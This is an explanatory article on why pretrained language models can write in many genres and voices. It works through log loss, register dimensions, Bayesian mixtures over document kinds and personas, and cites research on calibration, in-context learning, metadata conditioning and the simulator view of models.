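# Why pretrained language models can write in many genres and voices, and why that is not the same as following instructions

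## What a language model is trained to do

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of existing writing, after which it can continue a legal contract, a forum quarrel, a sermon or a short story in the style of the original. Researchers call it a *base model* until it is trained further to behave as an assistant. Base models write fluently in many genres but don't reliably follow instructions. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude start from a base model and follow instructions because of that further training.

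In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of an office story, which it continues. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. She does not know that David has been pursuing the same job for months, and he ends up giving her a lukewarm reference. The story is slight but coherent. Its plot depends on David knowing something that Linda does not, and the continuation stays consistent with that.

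A pretrained model may continue a request instead of answering it. O'Connor's lecture slides, *Instructions and Alignment* (2025), reprint a 2022 example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The output is grammatical and close to the subject, but useless to anyone who wanted the explanation. A much newer base model, Mistral AI's Ministral-3-8B-Base, released in December 2025, did something similar. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) records its continuation of the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The continuation began like a page from a homework-help website, with the name and number of the user who had asked, a time stamp from November 2013 and a heading for the one answer.

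All three texts came out of the same procedure, so the story needs no special explanation, and neither do the failures.

### From prediction to text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given some tokens, the network computes a score for each entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

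To get text out of such a predictor, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end or reaches a set length. Drawing tokens this way is called *sampling*. The text at the start is the *prompt*, and the text the model adds is the *continuation*. A prompt can be a request or any other text, such as half a sonnet, and the network computes the next token's probabilities the same way for both.

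Programs rarely sample from the raw probabilities. Always taking the most likely token gives generic and repetitive text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, while sampling strictly by the probabilities produces too many odd tokens, which are individually rare but common as a group. The usual compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the *temperature* before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the toy example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely. Consistent with this, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measured a drop in the quality of sampled text when its entropy, roughly the average unpredictability of its tokens, was too high or too low.

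The New Mexico team ran its prompts at a temperature of 0.1, so at nearly every step the program chose the model's most probable token. The homework page was therefore not a rare random result.

### The text it learns from

The model learns these probabilities from a training corpus. Makers of the best-known models say little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI has published the entire corpus behind its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a main training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, drawn from a larger pool.

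| Kind of text | In the pool (billion tokens) | In the training mix (billion tokens) | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 | 409 | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 2.56% |
| Papers with LaTeX notation | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% |

Three quarters of the training mix is web text, including shop pages, recipes, local news, fan fiction and arguments. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents, cut them to about 39 billion by removing spam, pages of the wrong length and anything not in English, and then removed duplicates until 9.7 billion remained. It also repeated the kinds of text it wanted more of, so the mix holds about three times as much code as the pool. It chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixes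 and using their results to predict which mix would do best on a set of tests. The "frequencies of language" that a model learns are therefore the frequencies of a collection that people filtered and weighted for a purpose.

Ettinger and colleagues left ready-made question-and-answer pairs and chats out of this mix and used them in later, smaller stages of training. Those stages come before the base model is released, so the base model has already been trained on some of this material.

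### The loss and where it is lowest

Training needs no human labels, because the corpus already contains the right answer at every position: it is whichever token comes next. The model receives a passage, gives its probabilities for the next token, and incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that is really there. The average penalty over a passage of T tokens is the *loss*:

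loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given the text before it". With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is in bits. A probability of 1 for the true token gives a penalty of zero, a half gives one bit, a quarter gives two, and one in a thousand gives about ten. (Training software generally uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the network's internal numbers, its weights, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, repeated over trillions of tokens, is called *next-token prediction*.

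At each position the model gets the true text so far, even if it predicted something different. This is called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). As a result, next-token training never grades writing that the model produced. The loss measures only the probabilities that the model assigns to other people's writing.

What does a model with a low loss look like? Suppose that a certain prefix turns up many times in the corpus, and that token A comes next 70% of the time and token B 30% of the time. The model gives A a probability of q and B the remaining 1 − q. Its average penalty at this point is

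−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q).

With q = 0.7, the average loss is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or 0.88 bits. With q = 0.9, the loss is a little lower whenever A appears but rises to 3.32 bits whenever B does, and the average increases to 1.10 bits. An even split gives an average of 1.00 bit, so the model with q = 0.9 does worse than one that gives A and B equal probability, even though it assigns the higher probability to the right token. At q = 0.99 the average is 2.00 bits, and at q = 1 it is infinite, because B sometimes appears. Setting the derivative to zero confirms that the minimum is at exactly q = 0.7.

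The same holds for any number of tokens. If P stands for the frequencies in the corpus and Q for the model's probabilities, the average loss is H(P) + D(P‖Q). H(P) is the entropy of the corpus at that point, which was 0.88 bits in the example, and no model can achieve a lower average loss from the prefix alone. D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the mismatch between P and Q. It was 0.22 bits for the model with q = 0.9, and it is zero only when Q equals P.

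Suppose that 70% of replies to a forum post open politely and 30% open rudely. Logarithmic loss is lowest when the model gives the two openings those same probabilities, so a model at the minimum, sampled at a temperature of 1, writes the rude opening three times in ten. If developers counted correct guesses instead, the best policy would be to guess the polite opening every time and never produce the rude one. That policy would be right in 70% of cases, while guessing the openings in their true proportions would be right in only 58%. Logarithmic loss therefore trains the model to match the full range of what people write after such a post, regardless of which replies are better.

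The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so lowering the loss token by token raises the probability of whole documents in the corpus.

Hardly any prefix longer than a few dozen words occurs twice, even in trillions of tokens, so for most prefixes there is no ratio of continuations, such as 70:30, for the model to match. The relevant minimum is the lowest achievable loss on new text from the same sources. To approach it, the network has to estimate what would follow a prefix from what followed similar ones.

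### How close real models come

The formula defines the goal of training, but whether a trained network reaches it has to be tested. One common test is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) cite strong evidence that base models are typically calibrated for the next token. They explain that a model that was 70% confident but right only 60% of the time could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence in such cases, and training should find such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated if and only if no improvements of this kind remain. They assume that training finds all the easy improvements, and give partial arguments for this.

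They also tested whether the spread of a model's answers reflects how likely those answers are to be correct, and not only the choice of words. For each question they sampled fifty answers at a temperature of 1, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and compared the largest group's share with how often that group was correct. Across more than 650 experiments, with models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, including small ones, but base models that wrote out their reasoning on math problems were not.

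This is good evidence that the argument about the minimum describes real networks, but calibration is a weaker property than a match with the corpus. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days are more likely to be wet. The match is also poor in some contexts. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) used prompts whose numbers determine how likely each option should be, and every model it tested put too much probability on one option. One possible reason is that writers rarely repeat such a sentence with each option appearing in the stated proportion, so next-token training gives models little practice in this.

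### What the formula leaves out

The loss depends only on the tokens of the corpus and the probabilities the model gave them. It has no term for a reader, a request, or whether anyone found the output helpful. Jurafsky and Martin point out that nothing in this training enforces that the generated text is true. Predicting a helpful answer lowers the loss only where the corpus has one. Where the corpus has one exercise after another, a second exercise is the better prediction, which is roughly why the request about the moon landing led to a request about gravity.

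The formula does not distinguish between speakers either. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24* (2025) describes a trial with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba. The prompt introduced a transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful bot, and ended with the user asking for a synonym for "bright". The model gave a poor answer as the bot and then wrote the user's next question too, because it was continuing a transcript, which contains both speakers' parts.

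The training loss leaves room for many genres and voices because it has no term that penalizes solemnity in a sermon or rudeness in a quarrel. The training documents share no single style, so a model that always predicted even, courteous prose would have a higher loss on most of them.

To make a chat product, developers put a base model through *post-training*, which covers all training after pretraining. It often begins with *instruction tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token loss but applies it to pairs of instructions and good responses. Developers then use methods that compare or score responses. To produce InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI had people write demonstrations and rank several outputs of its model GPT-3, and used both in training. *Reinforcement learning* has the model generate responses and makes high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come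 from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from a program that checks a mathematical result. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. These methods no longer train the model to match the frequencies of a corpus. The choice and order of methods vary. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists models that went through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, one that had reinforcement learning before DPO, and a version of Olmo 3 that had reinforcement learning without instruction tuning. Chat products also use a *chat template*, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, usually with another marker for standing instructions from the developer. The model writes the turns of a character called *the Assistant*. The user sees what looks like two parties exchanging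 messages, but the network receives a single string of tokens, including the markers, and computes probabilities for the next token.

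## How predicting text teaches genre and register

Suppose the boiler breaks down in a rented flat. The lease has a clause for this: "The Tenant shall give the Landlord written notice of any defect in the boiler within seven days of its discovery." One tenant texts a friend, "boiler's dead again lol, i think it's the pump. can you believe it". Another texts, "The boiler has died on me again, alas. I suspect the pump. Can you believe it?"

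The lease and the text messages belong to different *genres*, or conventional kinds of text. A lease names the parties, then defines its terms, sets out numbered clauses and ends with signatures. The lease and the messages also differ in *register*, the set of linguistic features that go with a situation of use. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models*, describe a situation by its communicative purpose, its audience, its mode (speech or writing) and the circumstances in which people produce the language. A judge may have to read the lease years later, so it names both parties and spells out the deadline. The friend already knows which boiler it is, so the messages don't need to specify it. The two messages share a genre and a register but differ in *style*, which Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis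 for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, define as the language habits of a person or a group.

Genre and register often go together, but texts of different genres can share a register. An insurance policy and a lease have different parts in a different order, yet their sentences sound much the same because the documents serve similar situations. The line between register and style is less clear. For Yang and Carpuat, register features are functional, meaning that they suit the situation, while style reflects personal habit. But they also cite the linguist Grieve's 2023 argument that individual authors write in subtly different registers, so an analysis of register picks up the same differences as the word counts that scholars use to settle disputed authorship. Computer scientists often use "style" more broadly, to include formality, which is closer to register, and sentiment, which is arguably content.

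### Counting the features of a register

In 1988, the linguist Douglas Biber developed a way to measure register, called *multidimensional analysis*. As Nieth and colleagues describe it, he counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar in texts from 23 registers, then used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of features whose frequencies rise and fall together from text to text. He found six groups, which he called dimensions, and named each one after the function its features commonly serve.

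The names of the two ends of each dimension below follow Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*.

| Dimension | One end | Some features common there | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved production | Contractions, verbs of thinking, "I" and "you", present tense | Informational production |
| 2 | Narrative discourse | Past tense, third-person pronouns, verbs of saying | Non-narrative discourse |
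| 3 | Explicit reference | Relative clauses with "who" and "which", nouns such as "discovery" | Situation-dependent reference |
| 4 | Overt expression of persuasion | Infinitives, "must" and "will", conditional clauses | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract information | Passives, linking words such as "however" | Non-abstract information |
| 6 | Elaboration on the spot | "That" clauses after verbs, "this" and "those" | Integrated information |

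Each feature has a weight, or loading, that measures how strongly it is associated with a dimension. On the first dimension, contractions have a loading of 0.90 and nouns have a loading of −0.80. A program counts the features in a text, and a weighted combination of the counts is the text's score on each dimension.

"I don't think that's the pump" is a very involved sentence. It has a first-person pronoun, two contractions, a negation with "not", a verb of thinking in the present tense, and a missing "that" after "think". An example from the informational end is "The engineer's report attributes the recurrent failure of the heating system to internal corrosion in the circulation pump." Nearly half its words are nouns, and many of the rest are prepositions and adjectives. For the second dimension, "Shaking his head, the plumber said he had found no leak" has six narrative features in eleven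 words: a clause that opens with a participle, third-person pronouns, the past tense, the perfect "had found", a verb of saying, and negation with "no".

Single sentences can only illustrate the dimensions. Nieth and colleagues used texts of at least 400 tokens because the counts are not stable in shorter ones. The dimensions also depend on the language. Milička and colleagues measured Czech texts using a scheme with 137 features and eight dimensions, including one that runs from spontaneous to prepared text. The features cover grammar and broad classes of words, so they would miss much of what distinguishes a lease from other texts, such as its numbered clauses.

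### Why the kind of text matters to the loss

Biber found his dimensions because linguistic features are correlated. Milička and colleagues point out that past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in fiction, since stories are usually about past events and other people. Both are scarce in legal contracts. A reader who has seen several of one can therefore expect more of the other, and a model can lower its loss by using the same correlation to predict the next token.

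Some invented figures show how much this helps. Suppose half the documents in a corpus are casual and half are formal. Where a writer can choose between "don't" and "do not", casual writers contract 90% of the time and formal writers 10% of the time. A model that ignores the kind of document can do no better than give each form a 50% probability, for a loss of one bit per choice. A model that takes the kind into account has an average loss of 0.47 bits. Over a document with forty such choices, the difference is about 21 bits, and contractions are only one of many such features.

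In principle, a model could improve its predictions in this way without any notion of casual writing. It could learn that one contraction makes another more likely, that contractions go with "I", and that "I" goes with verbs of thinking. But 67 features form 2,211 pairs, and an estimate of where the text falls on a few dimensions serves the same purpose with much less to store. The estimate also helps predict features that have not yet appeared in the document. Although next-token training contains no instruction to form such an estimate, it rewards any internal summary of the text so far that improves later predictions, and knowing the kind of text improves a great many of them.

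### How a prompt reveals its kind

A base model normally receives no label that identifies a text as a contract or a sermon. It has to work this out from the words. Let z stand for the kind of document. The probability of the next token is then

p(next | prompt) = Σ_z p(z | prompt) · p(next | prompt, z)

where the sum runs over all kinds. The second factor is the prediction for one particular kind: what would come next if this were a contract. The first factor is the probability, given the words so far, that the document is of that kind. The formula averages the predictions for all the kinds and gives more weight to the more probable ones.

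Suppose that one document in ten is a contract, and that "hereby" makes up one token in a hundred in contracts and one in ten thousand elsewhere. Before the first word, the odds that the document is a contract are 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, each "hereby" multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two frequencies, which is 100. The first raises the odds to 100 to 9, a probability of 0.92. The second raises them to 10,000 to 9, a probability of 0.999.

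The predictions change with the weights. At the start, the average probability that the next token is "hereby" is about 0.001. It rises to 0.009 after one occurrence, and after two it is almost 0.01, the probability in a document that is certainly a contract. The same change in weights raises the probability of "Landlord" and lowers that of "lol", although neither word has appeared. The absence of a word is also evidence, but weaker. A hundred tokens without "hereby" reduce the probability that the document is a contract from 0.1 to about 0.04.

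These figures assume that occurrences of a word are independent within each kind of text, but real words cluster. A newspaper column that makes fun of lawyers may use "hereby" three times in a paragraph. Suppose that outside contracts, one "hereby" raises the frequency of another to 0.005. The second occurrence then only doubles the odds that the text is a contract, raising the probability from 0.92 to 0.96 instead of 0.999. A good predictor has to give repeated evidence less weight, which requires finer kinds than "contract" and "other". In practice, z can be as fine as a particular website's product reviews, and it can include the speaker's traits and aims.

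Over a long document, an ideal predictor does almost as well without a label for the document's kind as with one. The probability of the whole document is the sum, over all kinds, of the kind's prior probability times the document's probability under that kind. This sum is at least as large as the term for the true kind, z. Lacking the label therefore adds at most log₂(1/p(z)) bits to the predictor's total loss, where p(z) is the prior probability of z. For contracts this is 3.3 bits, or less than a thousandth of a bit per token over 5,000 tokens. With N equally common kinds and a text of τ tokens, the extra loss per token is at most log(N)/τ. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a bound of this form for the best possible predictor on one class of mixtures. Most of the uncertainty about genre is therefore at the start of a document, and a good predictor can nearly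 always resolve it by reading further.

The formula also helps to explain how one model can write many kinds of text yet keep to one kind within each text. "The boiler" could open a lease, a news item, a manual or a ghost story. Each sampled token then becomes evidence for the next prediction. If the model happens to sample "shall", legal wording becomes more probable in the text that follows. Another run from the same two words may become the ghost story. When Milička and colleagues compared models with human writers, they gave each model the first 500 words of an existing text so that it had enough context to infer the style. The base models continued the text without an instruction to do so.

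### Tests on artificial languages

The mixture formula is true of the corpus by the rules of probability, but a trained network may or may not behave as though it computed such a sum. This is hard to test on real text because nobody has a complete list of the kinds of text in a web corpus or of their frequencies. Researchers have therefore built artificial languages in which they know both.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies the formula to prompts made up of examples. A prompt might contain the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and end with "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", though nobody explicitly trained it to learn from lists of examples. Researchers call this ability *in-context learning*. In the paper's explanation, z is a hidden "concept"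 such as the Wikipedia biography, where a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation, and the model infers this concept from the examples and uses it to predict the next word.

The obstacle is that the prompt is a very unlikely biography. After "German", a real one continues with "physicist", not with "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between two examples may count as evidence against the right concept. Xie and colleagues studied documents generated by a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves. They proved that, with enough examples, the most probable answer is still the correct one if, for every rival concept, the evidence inside one example is larger than the error that the join can introduce. (They measure the evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence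 between the two concepts' predictions, summed over the example's tokens.) Under this condition, the likelihood of each rival, relative to the right concept, shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, just as the odds against a contract shrank with every "hereby". Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join. If two concepts are too similar to tell apart, their predictions are similar too, so choosing the wrong one does little harm.

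The proof assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly. To see what happens without this assumption, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about ten million tokens from a mixture of five concepts. Accuracy rose with the length of the examples in the prompt and with their number, which went up to 64. When all the training documents came from a single concept, extra examples did not help. In-context learning also failed after training on random sequences that contained every possible transition between tokens. The networks therefore needed training documents of several kinds, each consistent within itself.

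Other results fit the theory less well. Changing the order of the same four examples altered accuracy by 10 to 40%. A 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, answered 81% of the prompts correctly, while an LSTM, an older type, answered 96% despite a slightly higher loss on ordinary documents. Two networks can predict their training text almost equally well and still differ greatly on prompts unlike it, because the loss mostly reflects how well a network identifies the type of an ordinary document.

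These experiments looked only at the answers, but *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for the probabilities p(z | prompt) inside the network. Its simplest example is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of one third. Suppose the first bit is a 1. It was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that came out as 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. If the next bit is also a 1, the two bits must be the fixed 1 followed by a random 1, so the observer is now certain of the position and knows that a 0 comes next.

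The general rule for such updates is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here x is the new token and η is the row of probabilities over the hidden states. Shai and colleagues call η the *belief state*. For every pair of states, the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting x and moving from one to the other. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule again, but it allows the hidden state to change.

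Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and for this process the rule predicts that the points form an intricate fractal. At each position, a transformer passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, called the *residual stream*, which had 64 entries here. They fitted a linear map from these numbers to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the linear map had not imposed the shape by itself.

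Two observers can agree about the next token and still disagree about later ones. In the cycle above, an observer who has seen "01" and one who has seen "10" both give the next bit even odds. But the first is sure that the bit after next is a 0, while the second thinks it is more likely to be a 1. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with many such cases, in which two random bits are followed by a third that shows whether they differ. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but the match with next-token predictions alone was much poorer (R² = 0.31). So the network retained information that made no difference to the next token but would matter later. Register often works the same way. A lease and a text message may both continue "the boiler" with "is" and differ only a few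 words later.

These processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Real language has far more possible states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a network could hold only a compressed version of the beliefs. Shai and colleagues also state that they found the beliefs but did not test whether the network computes them by Bayesian updating. The hidden state in their processes keeps changing, while a document's genre usually stays the same throughout. They expect their framework to cover fixed states as well, but they did not test this in the paper.

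### Telling the model where a text comes from

A web page's address gives a clue to what kind of text the page contains, but ordinary pretraining discards it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They used plain text for the last 10% so that the model would also work without addresses. They excluded the address tokens from the loss. In terms of the formula, the address gave strong evidence about z, so training could focus on how texts of that kind continue.

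A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests after 160 billion tokens of this training. Ordinary training gave 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Gao and colleagues then replaced each address with a random string, using the same string for every document from a site, and the average was still 56.7%. So the addresses helped by marking which documents belong together, regardless of what the names mean. This is what one would expect if the difficulty lies in sorting documents into kinds.

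The real addresses also made it possible to choose the kind directly. On a set of common-sense questions with no examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7%. With the address of the trivia site factmonster.com in front it scored 60.9%, and with that of the anonymous message board 4chan it scored 53.6%. The address evidently changed which answers the model made probable, and not only the wording, because sites differ in what their writers get right as well as in how they write. (The team could afford only one training run per setting, though it estimates that the results would vary little between runs.)

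The label can also do harm. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses in until the end of training and tested the model without them, its average score dropped to 50.3%. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) worked out why in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training*, using an artificial language. Its sentences grow from a single symbol in five rounds of expansion, and each round follows one of two sets of rules, which makes 32 possible grammars. Half of the training sequences began with labels showing which rules were used in some or all of the rounds. The team then gave the models the first few tokens of a sentence, without labels, and counted how often they completed it grammatically.

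| Tokens in the prompt | No labels in training | Labels for one round | Labels for three rounds | Labels for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Given only five tokens, models trained with detailed labels almost never produced a correct sentence. Higuchi and colleagues also tried to identify the grammar from the models' internal states. After five tokens, these models' states identified it no better than chance, but after 50 to 100 tokens most of the gap to the unlabelled model had closed. The researchers explain this with the two factors of the mixture formula. A label in front of the text makes it easier to learn how each kind of text continues. But the model then doesn't need to work out the kind from the words, so it gets less practice at this and does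 it badly when the prompt is short. A long prompt makes the kind obvious, so the model's better knowledge of each kind can help, though the model with labels for all five rounds never gained a clear advantage.

The average loss on unlabelled text showed none of this, as it was practically the same for all four models at both early and late positions. Gao and colleagues saw something similar on web text, where training with addresses improved the test results but not the loss. Average loss is evidently too coarse to show how well a model recognises the kind of text from a few words.

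The practical gain is still uncertain. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that addresses improved results when the prompt contained five worked examples but not when it contained none, which fits the pattern for long and short prompts. A model trained with both addresses and quality scores did worse than one pretrained in the ordinary way. The same study could not reproduce the results of Gao and colleagues, possibly because it used different data, models and test software.

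### Does the network really do this sum?

A trained network is an approximation, and there is evidence that it departs measurably from Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference requires that beliefs not drift in a predictable direction. In the contract example, the next token is "hereby" with a probability of about 0.001, which would raise the probability of a contract from 0.1 to 0.92. Any other token would lower it slightly, to 0.099. The average of these two results, weighted by their likelihood, is exactly 0.1. Where the order of the data carries no information, as in a record of coin tosses, the predictions must have the same property. A forecaster who gives heads 60% now must also, on average over the possible results of this toss, give heads 60% for the next one. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models as a source of expert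 judgement in statistics, cites a study from the same year that found that language models violate this property and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The finding seriously undermines the claim that a language model literally carries out Bayes' rule. It does less damage to the explanation of genre, which requires only that the kind of text helps to predict later tokens and that training makes the network's predictions depend on evidence about the kind. The experiments with one concept and with several support both conditions, as does the effect of a web address on a model's answers. The violation also concerns data whose order is irrelevant, such as a list of examples, whereas the order of the words in a sermon matters. Still, the exact figures in the contract example describe an ideal predictor, so we should not expect a real model to move from 0.1 to 0.92 at the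 first "hereby".

The approximation is likely to be worst where the network had little practice in training. Xie and colleagues' networks failed on prompts from concepts absent from training, although *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* also reports work in which transformers handled new classes of mathematical function. This matters for writing because people often ask for combinations that hardly exist, such as a recipe in the language of a lease. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might manage new combinations if it learned the content and the form of a text as separate parts of the concept, but they did not test this.

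Very short prompts are the other problem, even for an ideal predictor. Five hundred words of a sermon leave little doubt about what kind of text should follow, but a single line, such as the request about the moon landing, could come from an exam paper, a list of writing exercises or a parent's forum post, and each of these continues differently.

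## Imitating a speaker: personas and simulation

In a forum quarrel about rent, the genre and register stay much the same from one post to the next, but the writer changes. One poster rents out three flats and thinks rent control ruins cities. Another has had two rent increases in a year. A model that recognizes a forum quarrel can predict the insults and missing capital letters. To predict which side the next post will take, it must also estimate who is writing. A *persona* is a model's representation of a particular kind of speaker or writer, with traits, knowledge and aims, that the model can imitate.

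### What a speaker knows and wants

Suppose that in a story Anna puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben then moves the key to a teapot. When Anna comes back for it, the author writes that she looks in the "drawer". A model that tracks only the key will favour "teapot". If it gives "drawer" a probability of 10%, its penalty is 3.3 bits. A model that also tracks what Anna has seen might give "drawer" 90%, for a penalty of 0.15 bits.

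A writer's aims also help predict what they will write. In a letter to a tenant about the boiler, a landlord who wants her to leave is more likely to mention the notice period, while one who wants her to stay is more likely to offer a discount. In fiction, the author's aims matter as well as the characters'. If the villain plans to escape but the author plans for him to be caught, a good prediction of the last chapter depends on both plans.

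The mixture formula for kinds of document also works for speakers, with z as the speaker's state, including emotions, beliefs and goals. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) conclude from this that experimenters have to include in the prompt any trait they want to keep from one run to the next. For example, the description "a nurse of 40 from Ohio" fits many people. If one run of the model makes her a churchgoer and another makes her an atheist, neither run is an error, because the prompt allowed both.

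### Three accounts of the imitated speaker

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts with the people who wrote the training text. Each writer has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be. These lead to a communicative intention I, which is roughly what the writer wants to get across, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

(B, D) ~ p(agent), I ~ p(intention | B, D), U ~ p(utterance | I)

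The corpus contains people's utterances but not the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial and approximate versions of these states when they predict the next word, and that the inferred states then influence what the model generates, much as a writer's intentions influence what she writes. He does not attribute beliefs to the model as a whole, because the people who wrote its corpus disagree with one another.

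Andreas illustrates this with an encyclopedia written by three equally large groups of authors. One group believes one set of propositions, another believes a different set, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without labels showing who wrote each one. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted the first group, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A linear classifier could identify the author's group from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first group's articles, it generated that group's propositions 89% of the time.

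"Simulators", a 2022 essay by a writer using the name janus, compares a trained model to the laws of physics, which govern how things move but aren't directed at any particular outcome. The model likewise governs how a text continues, including what the people in it say and do. The essay calls the model a *simulator* and the things it generates *simulacra*, which can be anything from a scheming courtier to the weather. By this analogy, a character's wrong answer is weak evidence about the model, just as a student's failed exam is weak evidence about the laws of physics.

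Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, adopt these terms to describe chatbots without treating them as people. They say a chatbot plays a role. Unlike an actor who has studied one part in advance, a language model begins with a range of characters that would fit the prompt and narrows the range as the text grows. Shanahan and colleagues call this range a *superposition* of characters and compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre.

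The accounts differ in what they claim about the inside of the network. Andreas claims that the network represents a writer's state and uses it, which experiments can check. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the network represents its characters, since they are proposing a vocabulary. The janus essay argues from what training optimises that aims belong to the characters and not to the model.

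### Keeping many characters open

Shanahan and colleagues explain superposition with the game of 20 questions. A human player thinks of an object, such as a violin, and answers questions about it. A chatbot, they argue, does not choose an object at the start. Each of its answers rules out some objects, and when the guesser gives up, the chatbot names one of those that remain. If the guesser regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

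For an ideal predictor, this makes no difference to the finished game. The probability of a transcript x₁ … xₙ is

Σ_z p(z) · p(x₁ … xₙ | z) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The left side describes a player who picks an object z and then answers, and the right side describes a predictor that works out each answer from the earlier ones. The two produce any given game equally often, so we can tell them apart only by going back and sampling again.

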